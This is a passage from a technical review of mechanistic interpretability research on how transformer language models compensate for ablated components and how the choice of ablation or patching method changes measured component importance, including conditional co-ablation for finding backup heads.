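The response of the second negative name mover, 11.10, fell and then rose as the dose changed. When Ahmad and colleagues also controlled head 10.7 as part of the core, the response of 11.10 became nearly linear and its gain almost quadrupled. This agrees with the earlier finding that the two suppressors partly compensate for each other. It also shows that a component's apparent gain depends on which other components are free to respond.

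The two remaining heads, 10.1 and 10.6, barely changed. Both are on the original list of backup name movers, and head 10.6's direct contribution tripled when Gong and colleagues zeroed the name movers. The two experiments differ in their measures and in how many heads they remove, but the type of intervention may matter more. Swapping the two names changes which name the name movers write, but they still write one. If a backup responds to the absence of any copied name, nothing on this scale would trigger it. Similarly, McDougall and colleagues found that most backup heads responded to something in the name movers' output other than the direct prediction of "Mary".

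Deleting a head is also hard to place on the dose scale. A neuron's output varies along a single direction, so any replacement lies on the line through its two partner activations. A head's output is a vector, and a vector of zeros may not lie on the line through the head's outputs on two sentences. If it doesn't, the scale describes only part of the change the deletion made.

The count of seven depends somewhat on choices in the analysis. Ahmad and colleagues used a slightly different reference value for these heads than for the four larger models. With the reference from the larger models, all ten heads had reliable gains, although the predictions for new doses were less accurate. When they left the intact run out of the fit, two reachable heads no longer passed and one unreachable head now passed.

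### Where the law stops

The law holds only for doses between −1 and +1. Beyond −1 the responses level off, and only ten of the 68 components still followed their lines. Many ordinary ablations fall outside that range, which limits the law's use for interpreting past experiments. In GPT-2 Small, mean ablation put head 9.6 outside the range on 40% of sentence pairs and head 9.9 on 8%. For those pairs, researchers could not use a known gain to predict the amount of compensation.

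Ahmad and colleagues tested one kind of question at one position in the text, and they chose components whose weights point to words about truth. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays among these components may not hold for a whole model. They also say their work does not rule out true backups, which would have almost no connection to the core in the intact model and activate only after an ablation.

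One result does not fit a simple version of fixed gains, in which independent effects add up exactly. In the models with two core neurons, changing both at low doses moved the later components by more than the sum of the effects of changing each one alone. Ahmad and colleagues attribute the excess to the untouched core neuron, which keeps carrying the signal when only one is changed. That is closer to iterative inference, where a later component responds to the total state of the stream, than to a fixed connection between two particular neurons. It also means that adding up separately measured gains can underestimate the combined effect.

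### Opposition in undisturbed models

If opposition exists before an ablation, it should be visible in unaltered models. Consistent with this, Patrawala and colleagues found opposition between neighboring layers in five of seven model families. Their further experiments on Llama 3.1 8B show what this opposition is like.

The similarity scores between neighboring layers form two clusters, one near −0.2 and a smaller one near +0.1, so opposition is a distinct and common pattern rather than the tail of a random spread. It comes mainly from the MLP layers, whose outputs oppose those of both the previous MLP and the attention layer before them. The outputs of attention layers tend to point in similar directions.

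Patrawala and colleagues tested whether the next layer responds to the earlier one by scaling the earlier layer's output in the next layer's input from zero to twice its normal size. The next layer's opposition changed almost linearly with the scale, much as the counterweights did. By the reasoning of the dose study, a layer that writes in the same direction as the missing output when the scale is zero has a positive contribution of its own, which its opposition normally hides. This is closer to a backup than to pure erasure, because information from some other source must lead the layer to write in that direction.

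They then calculated how small changes in the next layer's input affect its output, separately for different directions in the stream. For the strongest directions in the earlier layer's output, the results clustered near −1, where the next layer removes everything the earlier layer wrote in that direction, and near +0.5, where it adds half as much again. Where neighboring layers did not oppose each other, most values were near 0.

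A value of −1 matches the erasure rule $f = -x$, one of the toy functions in the Hydra effect paper, so removing that part of the earlier output would not change the final result.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer adds several candidate features and the next layer removes those that do not fit the context. In the number 1,808,202, for example, a layer might mark the final "202" as hundreds, thousands or millions, and the next layer would remove the wrong options. Opposition was more common on numbers, dates and punctuation than on ordinary words, and it became more frequent further into a text, which fits their idea, but they did not test it directly. The idea resembles iterative inference, but under that hypothesis any later layer could make the correction, whereas this opposition comes almost entirely from the next layer. They find this puzzling because anything removed so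 quickly can be useful to only one layer.

Another study, *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026), measured the total opposition to a prediction by adding up the contributions to the predicted token's logit from every neuron and every channel of every attention head in 18 models. Six were small models trained for the study, and the other twelve came from other developers. The abstract gives the opposition as a median of seven times the support, while the introduction gives it as seven times the net. Only the second version is consistent with the arithmetic, because the net can be positive only if support exceeds opposition. For a net of 1 logit, it means about 8 logits in favor and 7 against.

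Opposition on that scale could allow a lot of self-repair through release, but Oskin does not show that the opposition shrinks when a supporting component is removed, and interprets most of it as the model keeping its residual stream organized. In the study's main model, which has the same layout as GPT-2 Small, about three quarters of what a layer adds to the stream is a fixed linear function of the state it receives. Removing an earlier output therefore changes that part of every later layer's output in proportion, without any component having to detect damage. The counterweights behave the same way, though this proportional change could help or hurt the answer.

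### The evidence on dropout

Self-repair does not require dropout. The Pythia models were trained without it and still compensate for removed components. McGrath and colleagues also trained their model without dropout or two related methods that skip whole layers at random, and it still showed the Hydra effect.

Dropout may also sometimes have the reverse effect, by preventing opposition between layers. Patrawala and colleagues point out that GPT-2 and Phi-3, which belong to the two families without this opposition, both apply dropout after the attention and MLP layers. Dropout randomly deletes parts of each layer's output, which might make it harder for the next layer to cancel that output precisely. The paper offers dropout only as a conjecture. The comparison includes just two families without the opposition, and the families differ in many other ways, including size and training data.

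Since GPT-2 still has backup heads and copy suppression, dropout may influence which kind of compensation a model develops. Settling this would require comparing two models that differ only in dropout, and neither of these studies trained such a pair.

Whatever the cause, compensation appears during pretraining. Ahmad and colleagues compared instruction-tuned models with their original pretrained versions and found that the same components responded to changes in the core. The original versions of Qwen and Mistral restored 22% to 27% of the lost margin, compared with 8% to 11% for the tuned versions. But the margin was much smaller in the original versions, so tuning mostly strengthened the response in absolute terms. Opposition between layers also emerges during pretraining, and Patrawala and colleagues found that it kept growing stronger in three OLMo models.

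These results show that models learn to compensate, but the studies don't test whether training rewards components for covering one another's occasional failures. Opposition between components could be useful for other reasons, such as preventing overconfidence or removing temporary information, and give some protection against ablation as a by-product.

### Disturbances that a model can meet

The worry about unnatural states applies to all these experiments to some degree. Patrawala and colleagues caution that removing or doubling a layer's output creates conditions that do not normally arise, and that the reversal they saw at zero may come from a different mechanism than the opposition in normal use. The worry applies less to the dose study between −1 and +1, where the core's activations are no more extreme than those it has on real statements. But the combination is still artificial, since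 at −1 the core has its activation for a false statement while the rest of the model processes a true one.

The responses inside that range are regular, which is evidence against a pure side effect. Arbitrary behavior in an unfamiliar state would be unlikely to produce nearly straight lines that predict responses to new doses, or to single out components whose weights align with the core. Many deletions fall outside the range, where the lines break down, so a side effect is a more plausible explanation there.

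Garg and Beck (2026) disturbed the input text instead of the model's internal parts. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, they deleted words, replaced them, scrambled their spelling or inserted irrelevant sentences. These changes resemble the errors in scanned or transcribed documents. They tested five language models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters on science questions, reading comprehension and common-sense reasoning. The models often still gave the right answer, although accuracy fell steadily as the damage increased. Deleting and replacing words did the most harm.

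They also trained two small transformers, with 4 and 10 layers and no MLPs, to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. Although the training sequences contained no errors, the larger model could reach 50% accuracy with 40% of the numbers corrupted. After further training on moderately corrupted sequences, it reached the same accuracy with 90% corrupted.

Garg and Beck copied activations from the clean run into the corrupted one, one position at a time. In the first layer of the 10-layer model, doing this at a corrupted position changed the right answer's logit about 20 times as much as doing it at a clean one. By the fourth or fifth layer, the clean positions had more effect, and near the end almost all of the effect was at the position where the model makes its prediction. Removing half or all of the heads in any single layer changed accuracy little on average. This is evidence against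 one specialized group of backup heads, but redundancy could produce the same result.

These experiments don't measure self-repair as Rushing and Nanda define it. Garg and Beck count an input as repaired if the model's output is still correct, and they describe their problem as related to repair after ablation but distinct from it. A sequence like 2, 4, 6, 8 repeats the same rule, so the remaining numbers can be enough for the right answer even if no component compensates for another. The experiments show that models handle realistic disturbances well, but they don't show whether counterweights and backup heads contribute.

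One of their findings does resemble the limits of the dose law. They compared a corruption's actual effect on the logit with the effect predicted by a linear approximation around the clean state. For small steps toward the corrupted state, the approximation was accurate whether the model recovered or failed. For the full step, its error was several times larger on inputs where the model failed. Models thus tended to recover when their response was close to linear, but this is a correlation, and the larger errors might result from failing rather than cause it.

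The fixed-opposition account could be tested directly without intervening on the model. Some ordinary statements must leave the core's activation near the midpoint, and the law predicts how much each counterweight should contribute on them. If the counterweights oppose the verdict less on those statements by the predicted amount, the opposition works the same way in normal use as under intervention.

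## Why the choice of intervention changes a component's measured importance

Ahmad and colleagues altered their core neurons by many amounts, but most studies intervene on a component in one way and report the result as its importance. That result depends heavily on the intervention. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured name mover 9.9 in GPT-2 Small in two ways on the same 1,000 pairs of sentences. Disrupting the head while the rest of the model worked normally lowered the margin by 0.29 logits. Restoring it while the rest of the model processed an altered sentence raised the margin by 2.58 logits. Both numbers are correct, but they measure different effects, so the importance of head 9.9 is defined only for a specified intervention.

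### Breaking a good run and restoring a bad one

Activation patching can copy a component's output from a run on an altered prompt into a run on the original prompt, to see whether the model stops giving the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising. Denoising copies the output the other way, to see whether the right answer returns.

They use two toy circuits to show that the tests can disagree completely. Components A and B both work in the good run and both fail in the bad one. The output is 1 if the model gives the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. In this table, the answer needs A **or** B:

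| Run | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good run | works | works | 1 |
| Good run, A broken | fails | works | 1 |
| Good run, B broken | works | fails | 1 |
| Bad run | fails | fails | 0 |
| Bad run, A restored | works | fails | 1 |
| Bad run, B restored | fails | works | 1 |

In this one, the answer needs A **and** B:

| Run | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good run | works | works | 1 |
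| Good run, A broken | fails | works | 0 |
| Good run, B broken | works | fails | 0 |
| Bad run | fails | fails | 0 |
| Bad run, A restored | works | fails | 0 |
| Bad run, B restored | fails | works | 0 |

If either of two components is enough to produce the answer, breaking them one at a time makes both look unimportant, while restoring them one at a time makes both look important. If the answer needs both components, the results are reversed.

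Heimersheim and Nanda compare backup heads to the "or" case, and a later head that depends on an earlier one to the "and" case. The "or" comparison is loose because backup heads usually compensate only partly, so breaking the main head still reduces performance somewhat.

Restoring a component can also credit it with effects that depend on other components. In another of their examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". With random words as the bad prompt, breaking the head, the neuron or the representation of either word removes the correct answer. Restoring the neuron alone recovers the answer, because the neuron's output in the good run contains the result of every earlier step.

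The results of both tests also depend on how the two prompts differ. If the good prompt is "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and the bad one is "Joe Biden is the leader of", patching finds components that distinguish the two people. It misses components that make the model answer with a country, because they do the same thing on both prompts.

### Interaction with the rest of the model

Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain the gap between breaking and restoring with causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that divides a cause's effect among the routes it takes. Let $Y$ be the margin, $a$ the good prompt, $a'$ the bad prompt and $M$ the component. $Y(a, M(a'))$ is the margin on the good prompt when $M$ has its output from the bad one. The two tests then measure

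$$\text{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')) \qquad\qquad \text{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$$

The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the loss from breaking $M$ in the good run, which is what most patching studies report. The pure indirect effect (PIE) is the gain from restoring $M$ in the bad run. They differ by an interaction term:

$$\text{NIE} = \text{PIE} + \text{INT}$$

$$\text{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')$$

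INT measures how much the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. In the "or" table, the NIE of A is 0 and its PIE is 1, so INT is −1, because B can produce the output without A. In the "and" table, INT is +1, because A has no effect without B.

The residual stream carries information past every component in a transformer, and later layers combine that information nonlinearly with the component's output, so the two can interact.

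The word "pure" can mislead, since the same identity also gives PIE = NIE − INT. Restoring a component measures its effect while the rest of the model is in its bad state, breaking it measures the effect while the rest is in its good state, and the identity gives no reason to prefer either state.

### Why interaction grows with distance

Suppose the output is the product of two signals, $Y = A \times B$, and both signals are 1 in the good run. If both are 0 in the bad run, breaking A in the good run lowers Y by 1 and restoring A in the bad run leaves Y unchanged, so INT, the difference between the two effects, is 1. If the bad prompt is closer to the good one and both signals are 0.5 in the bad run, breaking A lowers Y by 0.5 and restoring it raises Y by 0.25, so INT is 0.25. Halving the distance between the runs cuts INT to a quarter.

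Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a general version of this:

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top\, \bar{H}\, \delta_B$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses it. $\bar{H}$ is the curvature of the later computation (how much its slope changes from one state to another), averaged over the states between the runs. INT therefore cannot exceed the product of the sizes of the two changes and the greatest curvature. In an experiment that gradually moved the outputs of six heads from their good values to their bad ones, INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

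INT is zero if the component or the rest of the model is the same in both runs, or if the later layers add the two changes together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found very little interaction in transformers built with Tracr, a tool that compiles written programs into model weights. Some interpretability benchmarks use such models, so patching methods may look more reliable there than they are in trained models. The paper attributes the low interaction to Tracr models being piecewise linear, but piecewise linearity alone doesn't rule out interaction. The "or" circuit computes the larger of A and B, which is also piecewise linear, and it has an interaction of −1.

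To see how much this matters in practice, they ranked every attention head by breaking and by restoring, using three small models (GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M and Qwen2.5-0.5B) and the following tasks:

| Task | Change in the bad prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word, from singular to plural | 0.99 |
| Indirect object identification | The two names swapped | 0.92 |
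| Gender bias | A different profession | 0.83 |
| Greater-than | The first year now ends in 01 | 0.52 |
| Indirect object identification | Three unrelated names | 0.51 |

The IOI task appears twice, and its correlation nearly halves when only the bad prompt changes. The greater-than prompts differ by only two digits, so the number of changed words is a poor guide to how much the model's activations differ between the two runs.

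### Two rankings of the same circuit

The low correlation for the three-name version of the IOI task comes from whole groups of heads changing places. These heads belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues described:

| Head | Role | Gain from restoring (PIE) | Loss from breaking (NIE) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.58 | 0.29 | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.09 | −0.47 | −1.56 |
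| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.48 | 0.11 | −0.37 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 | 1.21 | +1.24 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.02 | 1.08 | +1.06 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.00 | 0.54 | +0.54 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.61 | −1.25 | +0.37 |

Head 9.6 ranks second of the 144 heads by restoring but 142nd by breaking, because the margin rises by 0.47 without it. Head 8.6 ranks 133rd by restoring but first by breaking.

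The name movers have a negative INT, as expected if other parts of the model compensate for them. But INT can be negative because other name movers were already copying "Mary", because suppressors weaken, or because backups strengthen, so it can't distinguish redundancy from erasure or backup. Three of the eight backup name movers (9.7, 11.2 and 11.9) don't have a negative INT. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also report that the sign of a backup's INT doesn't indicate whether the backup responds when the name movers are ablated.

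Ranking heads by restoring alone puts seven backups among the top 26 heads (the size of the circuit), compared with four when ranking by breaking, but it leaves out all the duplicate-token and previous-token heads and all but one of the induction heads. Those heads form a chain that detects a repeated name and passes the information along. Restoring one of them has little effect while the rest of the chain is still processing a sentence with no repeated name.

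Using more similar prompts doesn't solve the problem either. Swapping the two names makes the interaction small, and the two rankings nearly agree. But the swapped sentence still repeats a name, so this comparison barely tests the heads that detect repetition. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that an analysis based on this pair of prompts would also have missed those heads.

Researchers could instead patch a whole group of heads at once, which captures how its members work together. This gives only one score for the group, so researchers must still measure the interactions within it separately for every pair, triple and larger subset. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting interaction rather than trying to eliminate it. For single heads, this takes only one extra patched run per head. Averages can still hide a lot of variation, as for 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, where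 the gain from restoring varied between sentence pairs by more than its average size.

### Removing information without inserting any

Every replacement value adds information to the model as well as removing it. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these effects spoofing and deletion. Deletion removes the information the component's output carried about the current input. Spoofing inserts false information, so the model may treat the input as a different one or reach a state that no training text produced. For example, if a head's output is replaced with its output on a sentence about the Louvre while the model reads about the Colosseum, some of the damage comes from the inserted information about the Louvre.

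Li and Janson want to measure deletion alone, so they look for the constant that does the least harm:

$$a^* = \underset{a}{\arg\min}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}_A(x, a),\, \mathcal{M}(x)\big)\right]$$

$\mathcal{M}(x)$ is the intact model's prediction for input $x$, $\mathcal{M}_A(x, a)$ is its prediction when component $A$ outputs $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the difference between them. The same constant replaces $A$'s output on every input in the task. To find this constant, Li and Janson start from $A$'s average output and adjust it by gradient descent.

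No replacement that is independent of the input does less damage on average than the best constant, which is the one optimal ablation uses. The expected damage from a random replacement is the average damage from the constants it could take, so it can't be lower than the damage from the best one. Any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation must therefore be spoofing. On the IOI task, optimal ablation of the median component did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resample ablation.

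The choice also affects how good a circuit looks. Li and Janson compared circuits that researchers had built by hand with circuits from an automated search, replacing everything outside each circuit. Under optimal ablation, the search could reduce the loss by only 29% on the IOI task and 42% on the greater-than task without using more connections than the handmade circuits. Under the other ablation methods, it found circuits that were smaller than the handmade ones and had 70% to 85% less loss. Li and Janson take this as support for optimal ablation because the handmade circuits probably contain the important components. That assumption is weak for the IOI circuit, which failed one of Wang and colleagues' own tests of completeness.

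Optimal ablation also has a drawback for studying self-repair. It replaces a component's output with the constant that minimizes the model's loss, so it favors values that trigger backup behavior. A head responsible for most of the intact model's performance on a task could score almost zero if its backups compensated well enough. The score measures how replaceable a component is, which can be very different from how much it contributes.

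Experiments that restore components also need to damage the input first. Li and Janson tested GPT-2 XL's recall of facts, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, by either adding random noise to the words that name the subject or replacing them with an optimized constant. They restored five neighboring attention layers at a time at the last token and measured how much of the right answer's lost probability returned. The best five layers recovered 20.2% after noise and 42.6% after the constant. For a stretch of earlier layers that probably matter little, the average was 7.0% after noise and 1.7% after the constant. Recall therefore appeared more concentrated in a few layers when the constant was used.

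### Removing the found components or keeping only them

Researchers can test a set of components by removing it, or by keeping it and replacing the rest. Oskin did both on the study's main model. Removing 13 components changed the answer, while removing 13 random ones did not. Oskin also kept only eight components at the position where the model makes its prediction and set every other neuron and attention channel there to zero. The model still produced the same next token. Keeping eight random components instead did not preserve that token on any of the 115 predictions tested.

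Keeping only a few components disturbs the model far more than removing them. By Oskin's count, a prediction traced back through the model draws on only 1% to 3% of the components. Removing such a set leaves nearly the whole model intact, while a keep-only test runs those few components on a state made almost entirely of replacement values. The choice of replacement should therefore matter more in a keep-only test.

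*Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports that the choice of intervention can substantially change a circuit's accuracy. Its circuits consist of edges, the connections between components, and its main tests replace each excluded edge's value with the value from a corrupted prompt. When the replacement values were averages instead, the circuits for a task called docstring scored 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B but 0.92 in Llama-3.2-1B. Circuits that stayed accurate when the replacement values changed generally kept most of the model's edges.

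A removal test and a keep-only test can also give different sizes for a circuit. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studied how four models represent whether something is alive. Corrupting the 20 highest-ranked edges left less than a tenth of the original behavior in every model, but the circuits that could produce the behavior by themselves were often large. Twenty edges can be necessary but far from sufficient, as in the "and" table.

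The choice of replacement value can determine whether an experiment finds an effect at all. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested whether circuits work better on the kind of input they came from. Under resample ablation, they had a small but statistically significant advantage in every model. Under mean ablation, the advantage was not significant in any model. Under zero ablation, it disappeared, and in Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B it reversed. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the resampled values rather than from specialized circuits. The mean-ablation result is less decisive for the larger models because their shared core circuit scored close to zero under that method.

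### Gradient estimates and cancellation

Patching every component in turn needs at least one run per component, which is too expensive for the largest models. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from a gradient, which measures how the margin responds to a tiny change in each component's output:

$$\text{estimated effect}_i = (C_i^{\text{replacement}} - C_i^{\text{intact}}) \cdot \frac{\partial\,\text{margin}}{\partial C_i}$$

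The gradient estimate assumes that the margin keeps responding at the same rate up to the replacement value. Li and Janson object that gradients are local and can misjudge importance in a highly nonlinear model. The choice of run also matters when components interact, because a gradient from the good run approximates the loss from breaking a component, while a gradient from the bad run approximates the gain from restoring it.

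Erasure can cause a gradient to miss a component that matters. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the margin and a later suppressor subtracts 0.3. Near the intact state, weakening the head by 0.1 also weakens the suppressor by 0.1, so the direct and indirect effects cancel and the gradient is zero. Once the head has weakened by 0.3, the suppressor's output is zero and can't offset the loss of the head's remaining 0.2. Patching the head would therefore lower the margin by 0.2, although the gradient predicts no effect.

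In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found two classes of failure that cause attribution patching to miss components, and changed the method to address both. They also developed a way to bound the probability that the corrected method still misses a component. Attribution patching outperformed the other fast methods they tested, and the corrected version did even better. A researcher can use the corrected version to choose which components to patch, but an estimate near zero doesn't prove that a component has no effect.

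### When a learned direction beats the whole state

Some methods, such as distributed alignment search (DAS), learn which part of the model's state to copy. DAS trains a direction in the residual stream so that copying only the part of the state along that direction gives the answer the researcher wants. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) point out in *Whose Effect Is It?* that copying only this part often changes the answer more than copying the whole state, even though the whole state includes it.

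The reference is the last state before the output, where copying the whole state has the same effect as changing the entire input. When Qwen2.5-0.5B classified movie reviews, a direction trained with the usual objective moved the answer 3.0 times as far as the reference did. Across six small models, this ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8.

Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore exceed the whole only if the remaining parts push the answer back. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two states, $w$ the direction that moves the answer, and $d$ the learned direction, with length 1. Then

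$$\text{whole} \approx w \cdot \Delta \qquad\qquad \text{part} \approx (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

Take $w$ and $\Delta$ to have length 1 as well, with an angle of about 78 degrees between them. The whole state then has an effect of 0.2. A direction halfway between them has an effect of 0.6, and the rest of the state has an effect of −0.4. The learned direction has a larger effect than the whole state because it leaves out the part of the real difference that opposes the answer. This isn't self-repair, because there are no later components in the model that could respond.

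The usual objective rewards any increase in the effect, so training tends to find directions that increase it. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, to target the effect of the whole input, the directions' effects in fourteen models fell from far above that target to close to it. In earlier layers, the usual objective also produced directions that had an effect where copying the whole state had no significant effect. Most of the directions' effect there passed through attention.

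### What makes importance scores comparable

*Circuit Condensation* applies the same replacement rule to every circuit it compares, so its size comparisons are fair within the paper. Scores from different papers can be compared only if each paper describes its intervention in enough detail for others to repeat it. The description needs to include the good and bad prompts, the direction of copying, and the replacement value with the data it came from. It also needs to include whether the later components and the final normalization could respond, and where the result would fall on a dose scale if one exists for that component.

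Terms such as "necessary" and "complete" need a formula because their meanings can differ between papers. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) calls a component necessary if mean ablation brings the model's preference for grammatical agreement close to zero. It calls a circuit complete if removing it does as much damage as removing every component under consideration. Wang and colleagues call a circuit complete if it still matches the model when the same heads are removed from both. A circuit could therefore be complete in one sense but not in the other.

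The score can also misrepresent a component's importance. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that indiscriminate damage from a patch can raise the margin between the correct and wrong answers' logits, because the bad prompt makes the wrong answer likely and the damage makes that answer less likely. Reporting the two logits separately would reveal this. Counting correct answers can miss a component's large effect if the top answer doesn't change.

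Studies of self-repair should report more than a component's total effect. Comparing the total effect with the direct effect of the same intervention shows how much of the loss later changes in the model made up for. Results from both breaking and restoring the component show how much its score depends on the rest of the model. Studies that intervene on a learned direction should also report the effect of copying the whole state. Every result should include its spread across prompts.

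## Removing components in groups and predicting untried removals

Removing components together shows how strongly the effect of each one depends on the others. Two studies use group removals to make predictions. Gong and colleagues (2026) try to identify the heads that will matter once a known set of heads is removed. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, fits a model of effects to many group removals and tests it on removals left out of the fit.

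### When joint damage differs from the sum

Let $\Delta(M)$ be the fall in the margin when a researcher removes the set of components $M$. The interaction between two components or groups, $a$ and $b$, is

$$I_{ab} = \Delta(ab) - \Delta(a) - \Delta(b)$$

The interaction between $a$ and $b$ is zero if the effects of removing each one separately add up to the effect of removing both. It is positive if removing both does more damage than the separate removals predict, which happens when each can compensate for the other's removal. It is negative if removing both does less damage than predicted, for example because $a$ and $b$ are steps in one chain and removing either already breaks it.

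In GPT-2 Small, removing the three name movers lowered the margin by 0.28 logits, and removing the eight backups lowered it by 0.30. When Gong and colleagues removed all eleven heads, the margin fell by 1.30, which is 0.72 more than the two separate losses combined. This 0.72 is the interaction between the groups. The joint loss was also 1.9 times the sum of the eleven single-head effects (0.67), whereas the effects of a random set of the same size were roughly additive. Within each group, the joint effect was no larger than the sum of the single effects, so removing the name movers together did not reveal the compensation. The extra damage appeared only when the removed set included both name movers and backups.

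Interactions can also be negative. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* mean-ablated three sets of heads in each model: the five strongest induction heads, the rest of a larger community that contains them, and the whole community. In the four models where the five heads mattered by themselves, the separate effects of the two parts added up to well over the effect of the whole community. Adding up separate losses would overestimate the damage in these models, although it would underestimate the damage from removing the name movers and backups together.

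With three components, the joint effect has one more term:

$$\Delta(abc) = \Delta(a) + \Delta(b) + \Delta(c) + I_{ab} + I_{ac} + I_{bc} + I_{abc}$$

The three-way interaction $I_{abc}$ is the part of the effect of removing all three components that the single effects and pairwise interactions don't explain. The same split works for any number of components, but the number of terms grows quickly. Eleven heads have 11 single effects, 55 pairwise interactions and 1,981 interactions of three or more heads.

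### Scoring heads after the main ones are gone

Gong and colleagues' method, which they call conditional co-ablation, avoids measuring these terms one by one. The researcher supplies a primary set $S$, such as the three name movers. For every other head $u$, the method compares the effect of removing $u$ from the intact model with the effect of removing it when $S$ is already gone:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S \cup u}) - \mathcal{E}(z - z_u)$$

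Here $z$ is the list of logits for the whole vocabulary, and the subscript shows which heads are missing. $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits. It is the variance of the change across tokens, weighted by the intact model's token probabilities and averaged over prompts. Raising every logit equally therefore counts as no change. Computing $\mathcal{E}$ doesn't require knowing the right answer. Even an important head scores zero if it matters equally in both conditions.

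Before taking absolute values, the difference between the effects of removing $u$ with $S$ intact and with $S$ removed equals the sum of all the interactions that link $u$ to members of $S$. If $S$ contains three name movers, the sum has three pair terms, three triple terms and one four-way term. Measuring these seven terms separately would take all 16 combinations of the four heads, but the score needs only four: nothing removed, $u$ removed, $S$ removed, and both removed. The score does not separate the terms, so large ones can't be identified, and terms with opposite signs can cancel. When Gong and colleagues kept only the pair terms, the ranking of backups was nearly as good, so the higher-order terms added little on this task.

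Their proof that a researcher sometimes has to remove the primary set uses a small invented model. Suppose the components together add this amount to the answer's logit:

$$q + (1 - q)\,b$$

The primary path gives $q = 1$ while it works and $q = 0$ once it is removed, and the backup's output is $b = 1$. With $q = 1$, the total is 1 whatever the value of $b$, so removing the backup has no effect and the gradient with respect to $b$ is $1 - q = 0$. A head with no connection to the answer can have the same output, zero gradient and zero effect. The two heads differ only once $q = 0$, when removing the backup lowers the total from 1 to 0 and removing the other head still has no effect.

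The proof covers only scores computed from measurements of one head alone. It doesn't rule out finding backups in an intact model by comparing each head with the primary set. Real backups are also not fully dormant.

### How well the score finds backups

Gong and colleagues used sentences like the one about Mary and John to rank the 141 heads outside the primary set, then checked where the eight documented backups fell in that ranking. They summarized the ranking by its ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

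| What the ranking uses | State of the model | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head | Intact | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based estimate | Intact | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing the head | Name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Both | 0.941 |
| Whether the head's activity varies with that of the name movers | Intact | 0.93 |
| How strongly the head attends to the right name | Intact | 0.96 |

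The jump from 0.665 to 0.941 is the paper's main result, but the last two rows weaken the case that conditioning is necessary here. Attention to the right name identifies backups slightly better without removing anything, although a researcher must already know what name movers attend to. The activity measure needs only the primary set, but much of its success comes from favoring late heads, since all eight backups are in layers 9 to 11. Among heads in those layers, its ROC-AUC was 0.776, compared with 0.909 for conditional co-ablation.

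Comparing the intact model with the model after the removal seems to matter more than the exact measure. Subtracting a gradient-based score in the intact model from the same score after the removal gave 0.938. The result also held when mean or resample ablation replaced zero ablation.

Only eight of the 141 heads are documented backups, so ROC-AUC can be high even when some of the top-ranked heads are not backups. The eight highest-scoring heads included four documented backups, and the top twenty included about six. Some of the other high-scoring heads may be undocumented backups.

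The score could pick out heads that respond to any disturbance. To test this, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the margin and overall change in the output. When these sets replaced the name movers as the primary set, the ROC-AUC averaged about 0.40, slightly worse than chance. Finding the name movers' backups therefore depends on removing the name movers themselves, not just any heads whose removal does similar damage.

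The backups also responded gradually. When the researchers scaled the name movers' outputs down in four equal steps, the average loss from removing one backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104 logits. These even increases resemble the proportional responses that Ahmad and colleagues found more than a switch that turns on after a failure. Interpolating between the first and last measurements would have predicted the middle ones quite accurately.

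### What the added heads explain

A ranking of backups is useful for prediction if it helps a circuit match the model's behavior after components are removed. With the name movers removed from both the model and the circuit, the gap between their losses was 0.47 when the circuit had no backups and 0.30 when it included the documented ones. When Gong and colleagues instead added the eight highest-scoring heads, the gap was 0.24, compared with 0.50 for eight random heads.

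However, ranking heads only by their effect after the removal cut the gap further, to 0.18, with just one documented backup among the eight heads. A circuit can match one number because it contains heads with large effects, even if those heads do not do the repairing. The researchers therefore removed the name movers together with each set of eight and compared the result with removing the name movers and the documented backups. For the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation, the margin differed by an average of 0.99 per prompt. This is more than a third of the intact margin, although the researchers describe it as a close match, and the difference for random heads was only 1.24. The full distribution of predictions separated the two groups more clearly, with a KL divergence of 0.17 for the chosen heads and 0.47 for the random ones.

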